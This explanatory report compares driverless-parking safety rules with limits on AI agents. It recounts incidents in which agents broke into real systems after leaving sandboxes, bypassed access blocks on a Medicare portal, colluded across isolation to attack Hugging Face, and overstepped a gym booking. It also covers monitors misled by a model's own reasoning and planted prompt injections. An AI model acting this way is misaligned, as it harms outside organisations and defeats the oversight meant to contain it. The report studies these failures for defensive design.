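No person stepped in to stop any of these runs, which each involved 10 to 34 hours of work. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic found three of the cases in July, when it searched 141,006 old test runs after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own agents. The two affected organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything. The earliest of the three cases dated from April. The Opus 4.6 case, from January, came to light only in August because the first search had missed a set of runs.

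### What did the models have reason to believe?

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. It had told the models they had no internet access, so they arguably had reason to believe that real systems were part of the exercise.

By September, Anthropic had changed its assessment. It now found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, which it calls biased reasoning. They were also willing to risk harm to finish a narrow task, which it calls recklessness.

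The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed each tool result from the model's run, without the rest of the run, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system, but the model had clearly described only about 1% that way during the run.

These two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the copies had to answer the question, while the original model could ignore it and did so for 27% of its actions. But it described the results as simulated for another 72%, so the difference is still very large. Mythos 5 had also noted early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", before it decided that the internet it had reached was simulated.

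The researchers then restarted the run from chosen points and changed the evidence. When they added stronger signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. The model stopped publishing by its original route only when it was told outright that it was connected to a live machine on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

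Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because the test network could reach it and the names matched. When researchers added a record showing that the company had existed for years, the share of replays in which the model acted against the company fell only from 69% to 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the share to 23%, and nearly all of those replays involved only reading. A direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

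Anthropic was investigating its own models, and it relied heavily on other models to grade the results. The replays also begin partway through a run, so some of the bad behaviour may continue what the model was already doing. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents as well.

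### A research task and a gym booking

An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, describes how the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. The agent then retrieved public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

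The portal was supposed to give access only to public statistics, but it had a security flaw. *Services Australia*, a page in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, reports that the agent got past repeated access blocks. The agent therefore had some reason to recognise the limit, though it is unclear how it interpreted the blocks. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

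Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government seems to have noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of old runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The review may explain the delay until August, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI took another four weeks to send the email.

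The email went to an address for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that officials were furious about the delay.

Agents can also overstep in everyday use, with much smaller consequences. Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency describes an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period (ASD, 2026). The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal.

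The gym had a rule about when people could book, but its system evidently didn't stop the assistant from breaking it. The user had asked for a result but hadn't explicitly approved this way of getting it. It is unclear who noticed first, or whether the other customer got the place back.

### How often does this happen?

These cases don't establish a failure rate. Anthropic found six in July among the 141,006 runs it searched, or about one in 23,500, but the search missed at least one. In many of the other runs, the model may have had a working target and no reason to look elsewhere. A more useful rate would include only runs in which the task was blocked and the model could leave its permitted area.

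Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no other cases as severe. This result suggests that such incidents are rare, at least in the company's own testing and training. The result is weaker evidence about milder oversteps like the gym booking, which the search did not target.

The company also built a simulated version of the hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

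Outsiders know about only the incidents that companies find and choose to publish, or that victims report. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log such incidents systematically.

### Three causes

One cause was that Anthropic's tests needed a sealed network, but the network wasn't sealed and nobody had properly checked it. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks testers to verify the isolation before every test.

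The parking design handles missing limits well. The system at P6 checks its technical requirements before a car sets off, and the car moves only while it has permission, so it stays still without a connection. In Anthropic's tests, however, a missing barrier meant that an AI agent could leave its permitted area.

Other limits were too vague. Without a list of permitted targets, Opus 4.7 could mistake a real company for part of the exercise. The sentence about internet access only described the environment, so when it proved false, the model had no rule about using the connection. Anthropic now asks testers to name the permitted targets and actions, and to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet".

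A sealed network wouldn't solve this problem for agents that need internet access for their work. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions online.

Automated valet parking is only a partial guide to setting tighter limits on AI agents, because parking engineers can work from a floor plan. Somebody would have had to foresee that an assistant booking a class might change the waiting list in order to protect the other gym customer.

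The parking design helps least when an agent can recognise a limit but crosses it to pursue its task. The clearest example is the break-in that prompted Anthropic's search. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, even though they recognised this was outside their assigned tasks. People quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* said OpenAI didn't notice until well after the threat was contained.

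Mythos 5 is a less clear example, because it never firmly concluded that its target was real. In one experiment, though, researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

This is a reason not to rely on a limit stated once at the start of a job that runs for hours. Repeating the limit before each action, as a garage keeps renewing a car's permission, might help, but the agent could still ignore it.

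### A parked car does not look for a way out

When something blocks its route, a car at P6 stops and waits rather than looking for another way through. A positioning error might take a car out of its operation zone, but such errors are accidental and no more likely where the barrier is weak.

An agent with a blocked task may try one alternative after another, which makes it much more likely to find a weak point. After the internal research model lost its target, it scanned roughly 9,000 others. A garage with one unlocked side door is almost as safe as a garage with none, because the cars aren't programmed to search for exits. But if a sandbox used by thousands of agents has a similar gap, one of them will probably find it.

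In most of these cases, the agents left their permitted area after failing to complete their tasks within it. Opus 4.6 and the internal research model could no longer reach their targets, and Opus 4.7 had searched its target without finding the flag. The agent in the Medicare case had failed to get data elsewhere. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face case had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that an exercise can be solved and, before the real tests begin, to have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision.

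Anthropic checked three of its cases and found that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, possibly because that run looked so much like a normal exercise. In a few replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and the classifier blocked it again.

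An agent's reasoning can also mislead the system that monitors it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The sensors at P6 can fail too, but they don't rely on a car's explanation of what it is doing.

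An agent can act outside its permitted area without wanting to escape. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did. Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task once it realised that its target was unreachable, but the command for doing so didn't work because Anthropic had set up the test software incorrectly. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

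The internal research model had no such command. Researchers replayed its run with an added option to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model took this option within four turns of losing its target. When the replays started later, while the model was working out whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

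## What should an agent do when it reaches a limit?

A car that stops in P6 can usually stand there for hours without doing harm, so a secured standstill is a good minimal risk condition. An agent that stops also makes no further changes, but it may leave a change half finished, and other people and programs may already depend on the result.

In the design by Bensalem and colleagues, the care-home robot can stop much as a car does, or a person can take over. For purely digital work, a reasonable equivalent would be a state in which the agent makes no more changes, the systems it has worked on still function, and somebody can find out what it did. Halting the agent ends the changes but doesn't repair the systems or show what the agent did.

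### How an immediate halt can do harm

Suppose an agent moves $500 from a company's savings account to its payroll account, which is in a different system. The agent withdraws the money and then deposits it. If something halts the agent between these steps, the $500 is in neither account, and employees may not get paid.

A database change can go wrong in the same way. An agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new table and deletes each old record as it goes. If it stops after 4,000, any program that reads only one of the tables will miss thousands of customer records.

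Within a single database, programmers usually prevent half-finished work with a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. If the agent halts halfway, the database discards the changes. But an ordinary transaction can't include another company's payment system or take back an email.

For longer jobs, an agent can work towards checkpoints, points where everything done so far is consistent and saved. The agent moving customer records could copy them in batches of 500, check each batch, and leave the old table in use until the new one is complete. If it has to stop, it finishes or discards the current batch, and the shop's website keeps using the old table.

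How much an agent can take back depends on the action. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes between read-only, reversible, compensatable and irreversible operations. Moving a file to the bin is reversible because the agent can put the same file back. A card payment is usually compensatable, meaning a later action can offset it. The shop can refund a mistaken charge, but the customer will see both entries on the statement and may have paid an overdraft fee in between. Publishing a customer's address is irreversible because deleting the page doesn't make readers forget the address.

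An agent should leave irreversible steps until as late as possible. If it has to book a flight, reserve a hotel and email the traveller, it should send the email last, when it no longer expects to cancel anything.

### Refuse, pause, undo or hand over

Refusing a single step makes sense when only that step is the problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when a classifier blocks one of the coding agent's actions, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. After a wrong block, Claude normally has to make one more attempt, whereas a system that halted at every refusal would abandon the whole job.

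OpenAI's reviewer for Codex also gives reasons for its denials. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of them.

The alternative can also be worse than the original plan. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked it. Because an agent may keep trying, Claude Code stops after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session and asks a person what to do. If it is running unattended, the process ends, which could leave a change half finished.

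Pausing is better than refusing a single action when the conditions for the whole job no longer hold. If the shop's order database is out of date, the agent should stop making refunds until the database is current, because every refund relies on the same records. Pausing at a checkpoint often causes few problems, but prices and reservations expire, and a program that has locked a record keeps other programs waiting for it.

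Undoing earlier steps makes sense when the agent can't finish the job and leaving it half done would cause harm. However, the agent needs access to undo its work. For example, if an employee revokes its credential to stop a faulty run, the agent can no longer pay back $500 it withdrew. The agent may also have misunderstood the situation, so its attempt to clean up could make things worse. It is usually safer for ordinary software to reverse the changes, using its own narrow permissions and steps tested beforehand.

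Bilal and colleagues describe this kind of preparation for agents that run IT systems. If a website slows down after an update, an agent might propose switching off the new feature. The surrounding system checks the proposal, makes the change on a small part of the service first, and reverses it if certain measurements get worse.

Handing a decision to a person is appropriate when the agent lacks the authority or information to make it, for example when a customer and a courier disagree about whether a parcel arrived. This works badly as the only fallback, because the person may be asleep or busy. A Level 4 car has to reach safety without waiting for a person, and an agent should likewise bring its work to a stable state before it calls for help.

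### When the agent can't tell what happened

Before an agent can stop safely or undo anything, it needs to know which of its actions took effect. Suppose the shop's agent requests a refund and the connection times out. The payment system may have paid the refund and its reply got lost, so the agent must not pay again. But if the request never arrived, the customer is still waiting for the money.

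Wang defines operational ambiguity as a situation in which two histories look identical to the agent, but no single next step is safe after both. The agent can then only guess. A more capable model may guess better, but it can't guarantee the right choice without more information.

The payment system can let the agent look up whether the original refund went through, or it can make one step safe in either case. For instance, if each refund has its own ID, the payment system can recognise a repeated request and pay only once, so the agent can resend the request without knowing whether the original went through.

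Wang tested such improvements with the models Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each comparison kept the task, the model and the fault the same and changed only the interface between the agent and its tools. The better interfaces could give more information or protection, but they couldn't do the task for the agent.

| Fault introduced | What the better interface provided | Change in the result |
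|---|---|---|
| Connection interrupted during a job | A lasting ID with which to continue the same job | Recovery up 100 percentage points |
| Running program loses its memory of the job | A saved record of the job's progress | Recovery up 100 points |
| Action succeeds but the reply gets lost | Protection against carrying out the same action twice | Duplicate actions down 57 points |
| Data or permissions change before the agent acts | A check that both are still valid at the moment of the change | Unsafe changes down 50 points |
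| Tool reports the wrong outcome | Evidence of the actual outcome | False final reports down 28 points |

The 100-point gains are less surprising than they look, because the experiment removed the saved record that an agent needed to continue and then introduced the fault that made the record necessary. Still, all three models failed every time without the record, so using a better model did not make up for its absence.

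Better models made more difference to the agents' final reports. Evidence of the actual outcome reduced false reports by 35 points for Qwen and 48 for DeepSeek. It made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose claims were already cautious.

Wang counted a run as correct if the agent aborted, refused or escalated to a person when the task's rules called for it. Many tests of agents would count these runs as failures. The large drop in unsafe changes came partly from runs in which the agent rightly changed nothing. But Wang gives no separate rates for aborting, refusing and escalating, so the experiments offer little evidence on whether agents ask for help when they should.

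Most of the tests used artificial systems, and Wang introduced the faults on purpose, so the percentages don't indicate how often real agents make duplicate payments. A smaller test with a real database gave similar results. The weaker interfaces led to nine duplicate actions and three unsafe changes, and the better ones led to none.

### Agents that keep going

Some agents have no limit to reach. For *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to search 6,549 publicly available agent projects for code that could make an agent repeat itself indefinitely. It flagged 74 possible faults, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, by reading the code.

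None of the 68 loops had an effective limit. The most common gaps were these:

- 17 had no limit on retries after an error.
- 16 had no limit on repeated tool calls.
- 14 let several agents talk to each other without a limit on the number of turns.
- 9 were larger workflows that could return to an earlier step again and again.

In the other 12, agents kept triggering themselves through new messages, delegated tasks or evaluations of their own work. Time limits and spending budgets could also have stopped many of the loops, but the projects had none that covered the repeated steps.

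In one project, a planner requests a plan from a model and retries whenever it can't parse the answer or rejects the plan. If the model keeps returning unusable plans, the planner retries forever. In a sample assistant from the chip company NVIDIA, the program adds a corrective message after an empty answer and tries again, so each request is longer than the one before.

Many toolkits for building agents already have a setting for the maximum number of turns. Some developers leave it out or switch it off, and others put it in the wrong place. A limit of ten turns for a helper agent achieves little if another part of the program keeps restarting the helper.

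The search covered Python projects built with eight toolkits, and only 0.7% of them had a confirmed fault. The true share is probably higher, because when Hou and colleagues checked the results of two other methods, they found seven faults that their own program had missed. But a confirmed fault means that the code allows an endless loop, and the researchers didn't measure how often one happens in practice.

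The main danger in 65 of the 68 cases was a large bill for using the model, along with less capacity for other users. The consequences are worse if the loop includes an action in the outside world, as when the shop's agent kept resending a $50 refund. The developer of such an agent should set a maximum number of attempts and a time limit for the whole job, and also has to decide what happens when the agent reaches the maximum, because a retry limit that simply kills the program can leave a transfer half finished.

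### People approve almost everything

Coding agents have long handed decisions to people by asking for permission. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) warned that constant requests cause "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's requests, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026.

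Whether people notice a dangerous request is a better test of their care than how often they approve requests, since most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic had an outside company hire 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

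The classifier in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It caught 800 that the testers approved, while the testers caught six that it allowed. Anthropic was comparing its own product with the alternative. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files are at risk. But these conditions probably don't account for the whole difference, and they don't explain why testers got worse as a session went on.

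The classifier does less well on some other tests. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

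Sandboxes reduce the number of permission requests that people have to judge. Anthropic found that its sandbox cut them by 84%.

OpenAI combined a sandbox with automatic review. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions from its own staff, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, according to Trębacz and colleagues. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. The automatic reviewer allowed 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

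A person who gets three requests instead of 720 has time to think about each one. But the person gets only three because the reviewer judged the other 717, and OpenAI's testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands it should have stopped.

People seem to pay more attention when they review a whole plan than when they review a single action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the difference may be that rejecting a plan is a normal way to improve it. Even so, users can judge a plan more easily than one command out of context, because a plan describes what the agent intends to achieve.

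Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt it more often while it works. This is a better use of their attention, as long as they notice when something goes wrong. They still leave more than 90% of its steps uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. An agent's questions are therefore an important part of handover, although an agent that has misunderstood its task may not ask when it should.

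### What happens when drivers take over

Car researchers have studied a similar handover for years. In a typical experiment, a person sits in a simulator, often reading or doing some other task, while the car drives itself. The car then signals the person to take over, and the researchers measure how long the person takes to do so.

A review of this research, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), found that average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. Drivers generally responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they had been doing something else, especially if it took a lot of thought.

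At 100 km/h, a car travels about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 550 metres in 19.79 seconds. Designing for the average driver would therefore leave many others with too little time.

A quick takeover can still be unsafe. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier research showing that safety also depends on how busy drivers are and how well they understand the situation. A driver may take the wheel within a second and then steer into a car they hadn't seen. Researchers therefore also measure how hard drivers brake and steer after taking over, and how close they come to a collision.

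The harder part of taking over from an agent is likely to be understanding the situation. A driver can look up and see the road, but an employee who takes over six hours into a job has to work out what the agent has changed, what it was about to do, and which of its assumptions were wrong. More time helps only if people use it to look at the right information. Anthropic's testers presumably had more than three seconds to read the dangerous command, yet most still approved it.

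Agents have an advantage over cars on a motorway because they can often wait. If an agent has saved its work at a checkpoint, it may not matter whether a person responds in three seconds or three hours. Designers should set the deadline for a response based on how long the job can be paused without causing harm. For example, a draft report can wait all weekend, but a customer with money missing from an account needs help sooner.

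### An exit procedure for the refund agent

Suppose the shop's agent again stops receiving confirmations from the payment system. This time, the shop has given every refund its own ID and prepared a procedure for its ordinary software to carry out. The times are examples that a real shop would adjust.

| Part of the procedure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A refund has no confirmation after 10 seconds |
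| Immediate action | The software blocks new refunds in all conversations and looks up the status of those already sent |
| State saved | The ID, order, amount, card and time of each unconfirmed refund, and what the agent has told the customer |
| Person notified | The employee on duty for payments, if any refund is still unconfirmed after one minute |
| Time limit | The employee has 15 minutes to respond before the software alerts a manager, and refunds stay blocked until someone does |
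| Condition for restarting | Confirmations are arriving again, every refund has a known status, and the employee has approved the restart |

At the shop's limit of one refund every two seconds, the agent could send about five refunds, worth at most $250, before the block begins. The software doesn't try to cancel them, because some may have gone through and most are probably legitimate. If the status of every refund becomes clear within a minute, the software lifts the block by itself, as a car drives on after giving way to a pedestrian.

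Meanwhile, the agent can look up orders and answer questions, since neither depends on the payment system. It tells affected customers that the shop is checking their refund. It must not tell them that the money is on its way, because nobody knows yet whether it is.

The software saves the details in the shop's own database, because details kept only in the agent's conversation could be lost if the conversation got too long or the program crashed. The employee receives one message with all the unconfirmed refunds, the time the problem began and the decision the shop has to make. Five separate alerts, each with an "approve" button, would encourage the same careless clicking as a coding agent's permission requests.

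Refunds never resume automatically when the time limit runs out. If neither the employee nor the manager responds, customers wait longer for their money, which is unpleasant but usually easier to put right than hundreds of mistaken payments. The shop could also promise that an employee will settle any open refund by hand within one working day, so that a technical fault doesn't keep a customer waiting indefinitely.

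Before the restart, the employee checks each unconfirmed refund against the payment system's records. If a refund went through, the agent tells the customer. If it didn't, the agent sends it again with the same ID, so the customer can't receive the money twice even if the records are wrong. The employee also finds out why the confirmations stopped, since the same fault could return. For the first hour after the restart, the software allows only one refund a minute.

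## Could environments for AI agents be approved as garages are?

The shop set its refund agent's limits, tested them and decided by itself that they were good enough. Bosch and Mercedes-Benz couldn't make that decision alone at P6, because the Federal Motor Transport Authority also had to approve their system. A similar arrangement for agents would need somebody to make the system, somebody to prepare and maintain the place where it works, and an authority to approve both together.

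Usually, one company trains an agent's model and another adds the tools and instructions. The shop may buy the finished agent, but it connects the agent to its own order database, sets the refund cap and keeps the records up to date. The shop is therefore the counterpart of a garage operator, a role it shares with its payment company, which determines how quickly a revoked credential stops working.

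The authority's role is mostly unfilled. The shop can hire an auditor, but no public authority in the EU, Singapore or the US seems to check whether a particular agent suits a particular company's systems.

### What exists in 2026

| Instrument | What it mainly limits | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The task | Yes, but the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet |
| Singapore's framework for agents | The agent's tools, the systems it can reach and its independence, so part of its environment | No |
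| US standards agency's work on agents | Nothing directly; it concerns security, identity and connections to other systems | No |
| AIUC-1, a private certification standard | The agent's permissions and communication channels, among other things | No, unless a contract requires it |

The EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. A provider could therefore write something like an ODD into the instructions. For high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, the company using the system must follow those instructions, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. But providers carry out most of these assessments themselves, and they assess the system rather than each customer's premises or databases. Handling refunds is unlikely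 to count as high-risk.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), deals more directly with the agent's surroundings. It distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how far it chooses the steps itself. An agent with only sandboxed tools can't affect other systems. One with internal tools may be able to change the company's databases, and one with external tools may be able to change data held by other companies.

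IMDA recommends setting these limits at the planning stage and requiring human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. The company deploying the agent makes these decisions and needs no outside approval. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

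The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. NIST publishes voluntary standards and guidance and doesn't license AI products.

Private certification could fill part of the gap. Reid and colleagues cite AIUC-1 for controls such as limiting agents' permissions and listing the channels through which they may communicate. An auditor can check such controls in one company's systems. But a certificate for a shopping agent provides little assurance about the websites it will visit, whose owners may not want it there.

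### Who may admit an agent?

At P6, the driver and the service provider both agree before the car moves. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court over what happens when only the user agrees.

The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can log in to a user's Amazon account, look at products and start a purchase. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's requests, which would have let Amazon recognise and block them. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and told it to stop (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued in November.

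Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a precedent helpful to Amazon, a 2016 ruling that Facebook could revoke another company's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords with that company.

In March 2026, a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued. The judge found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*.

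The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction on 4 August. It read the hacking law as applying to a person who enters a computer system and considered the assistant a tool. The user was therefore the one who had accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) explains that the judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users of agents criminally liable.

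Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. In the latest ruling, on 10 September 2026, the appeals court refused and left the August decision in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The case continues in the district court.

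Perplexity's victory is narrow. The appeals court decided only that, on the facts so far, Amazon was unlikely to win under the two hacking laws. It didn't rule that a user may bring an agent into any website, and it noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon soon used those terms against another company. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Users saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating the conditions they had accepted. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that also relied on contract law.

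Some of Amazon's objections to Muse concern security. Amazon says the agent doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can use those details without seeing them. Amazon also objects on commercial grounds that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. A site owner that decides alone which agents to admit can refuse one for either reason, or cite security when its real reason is commercial.

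An independent authority could separate the two. It might require agents to identify themselves and protect passwords, but not to look at personalised recommendations. However, an agent that identifies itself is easier to block, whereas a car at P6 identifies itself to a garage whose operator wants it there. The agent's maker therefore has little reason to cooperate unless approval comes with some right to enter.

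Such a right would be controversial. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman argues that websites need some power to keep out hostile visitors but will claim more than they need. If courts enforce every site's terms strictly, users may break them without knowing, but otherwise Amazon has to admit agents that it has clearly refused.

### When an action passes from one company to another

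Even when a site owner welcomes an agent, the agent's user and maker can no longer control everything that happens. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by the rules the agents share. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent. In a shared marketplace, several organisations follow a common agreement, and each governs its own agents. On the open internet, an agent may meet others with which it shares no rules.

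A company may not notice that its agent is dealing with an unknown agent, because the company itself has installed nothing new. For example, a shop controls its own refund agent, but a customer may send another agent to ask for the refund.

A garage that serves several makes of car is most like the marketplace, because the companies agree in advance on messages and on who is responsible at each point. Agents that deal with each other, however, often have not agreed when responsibility passes.

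Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that sends an agent to buy server hardware in an online marketplace, with a spending limit of $20,000. The negotiation with the seller's agent takes a few days, and partway through, the company realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit in its own system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller doesn't know about the correction and can begin acting on the deal.

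The mistake is the buyer's, but the buyer can no longer correct it alone. Its practical remedy is the marketplace's process for disputes. Each participant could have prevented or reduced the loss in a different way:

- The buyer could have made the agent confirm its limit immediately before committing.
- The marketplace could have required both agents to confirm the terms in a standard form, and allowed a cooling-off period before the deal became final.
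- The buyer and seller could have agreed beforehand what words such as "authorised" mean, since their systems may use the same word differently.

To settle a dispute, the companies also have to establish what happened. Each has records of its own agent, but those records may not match. Reid and colleagues recommend an identity system that links every agent to a responsible person or organisation, and a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each company would sign the entries for its own agent. The signature would stop the company from later denying that it made an entry, though it wouldn't prove that the entry is true.

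Marketplaces are a more promising place to start than the open internet because a marketplace owner can impose all this as a condition of entry. The owner already has a contract with every participant and can exclude those who break the rules. But the owner may have a commercial interest in the outcome, as Amazon does, so it can't fully replace an independent authority.

### Places that change overnight

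P6's ramps stay where they are and its operator knows about building work in advance, but a web page can change between two visits. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for the agents reading it. A flaw in the platform also let people edit existing posts without logging in, so a post could become dangerous after somebody had checked it.

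An agent's environment can even expand while it works. In a test by the security company Zenity Labs, planted instructions made an agent set up a new chat connection and accept messages through it from an attacker's bot. An inspection done before the agent started work would not have covered that connection.

Models and their instructions change as well. In 2026, IMDA updated its framework with advice on managing changes, because a small change to an agent can have a disproportionate effect.

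One reply is to make approval depend on new tests after certain changes, as parking rules already do to some extent. For the refund agent, a new model, tool or payment system might require new tests, but a new product in the catalogue wouldn't.

Retesting could take many runs. Suppose the shop wants to show that its agent makes the wrong decision in fewer than 1% of cases. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1% would get through 300 independent test cases without a mistake about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so the shop needs roughly 300 error-free cases for 95% confidence. To show an error rate below one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 error-free cases, and it can't simply count the old results after it changes the model.

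The shop could run those cases overnight in a copy of its systems, which is much easier than driving a car round a garage thousands of times. But the result is reliable only if the test cases resemble what customers, including dishonest ones, write.

The shop can also retest less when it changes models. If the payment system refuses any refund above what the customer paid, that limit works the same way with a new model. An approval could concentrate on limits like this, which depend on the environment, and require less evidence about the model's judgement. This is probably the best argument for approving environments, since the same limits can protect the shop through several generations of models.

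Neither reply works as well for someone else's website. A company can't put another company's agents in its own test environment, so it has to build imitations of them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as less reliable than testing the real agents together. Testing each agent separately isn't enough either. The paper explains that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group, because they can repeat and reinforce each other's errors.

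### Approving kinds of place

German authorities have struggled to start approving individual operating areas for driverless cars. There are far more online shops than garages suitable for these cars, so inspectors could not check every shop's systems.

The authority could instead approve a class of environments, as the EU's parking rules may allow for garages. A class for refund agents might have these conditions:

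- The payment system refuses refunds above what the customer paid.
- Every refund has its own ID, and the agent can look up whether it went through.
- A revoked credential stops working within 10 seconds.
- Refunds stop when the order data is more than an hour old.
- The shop keeps a record of every request and its result.

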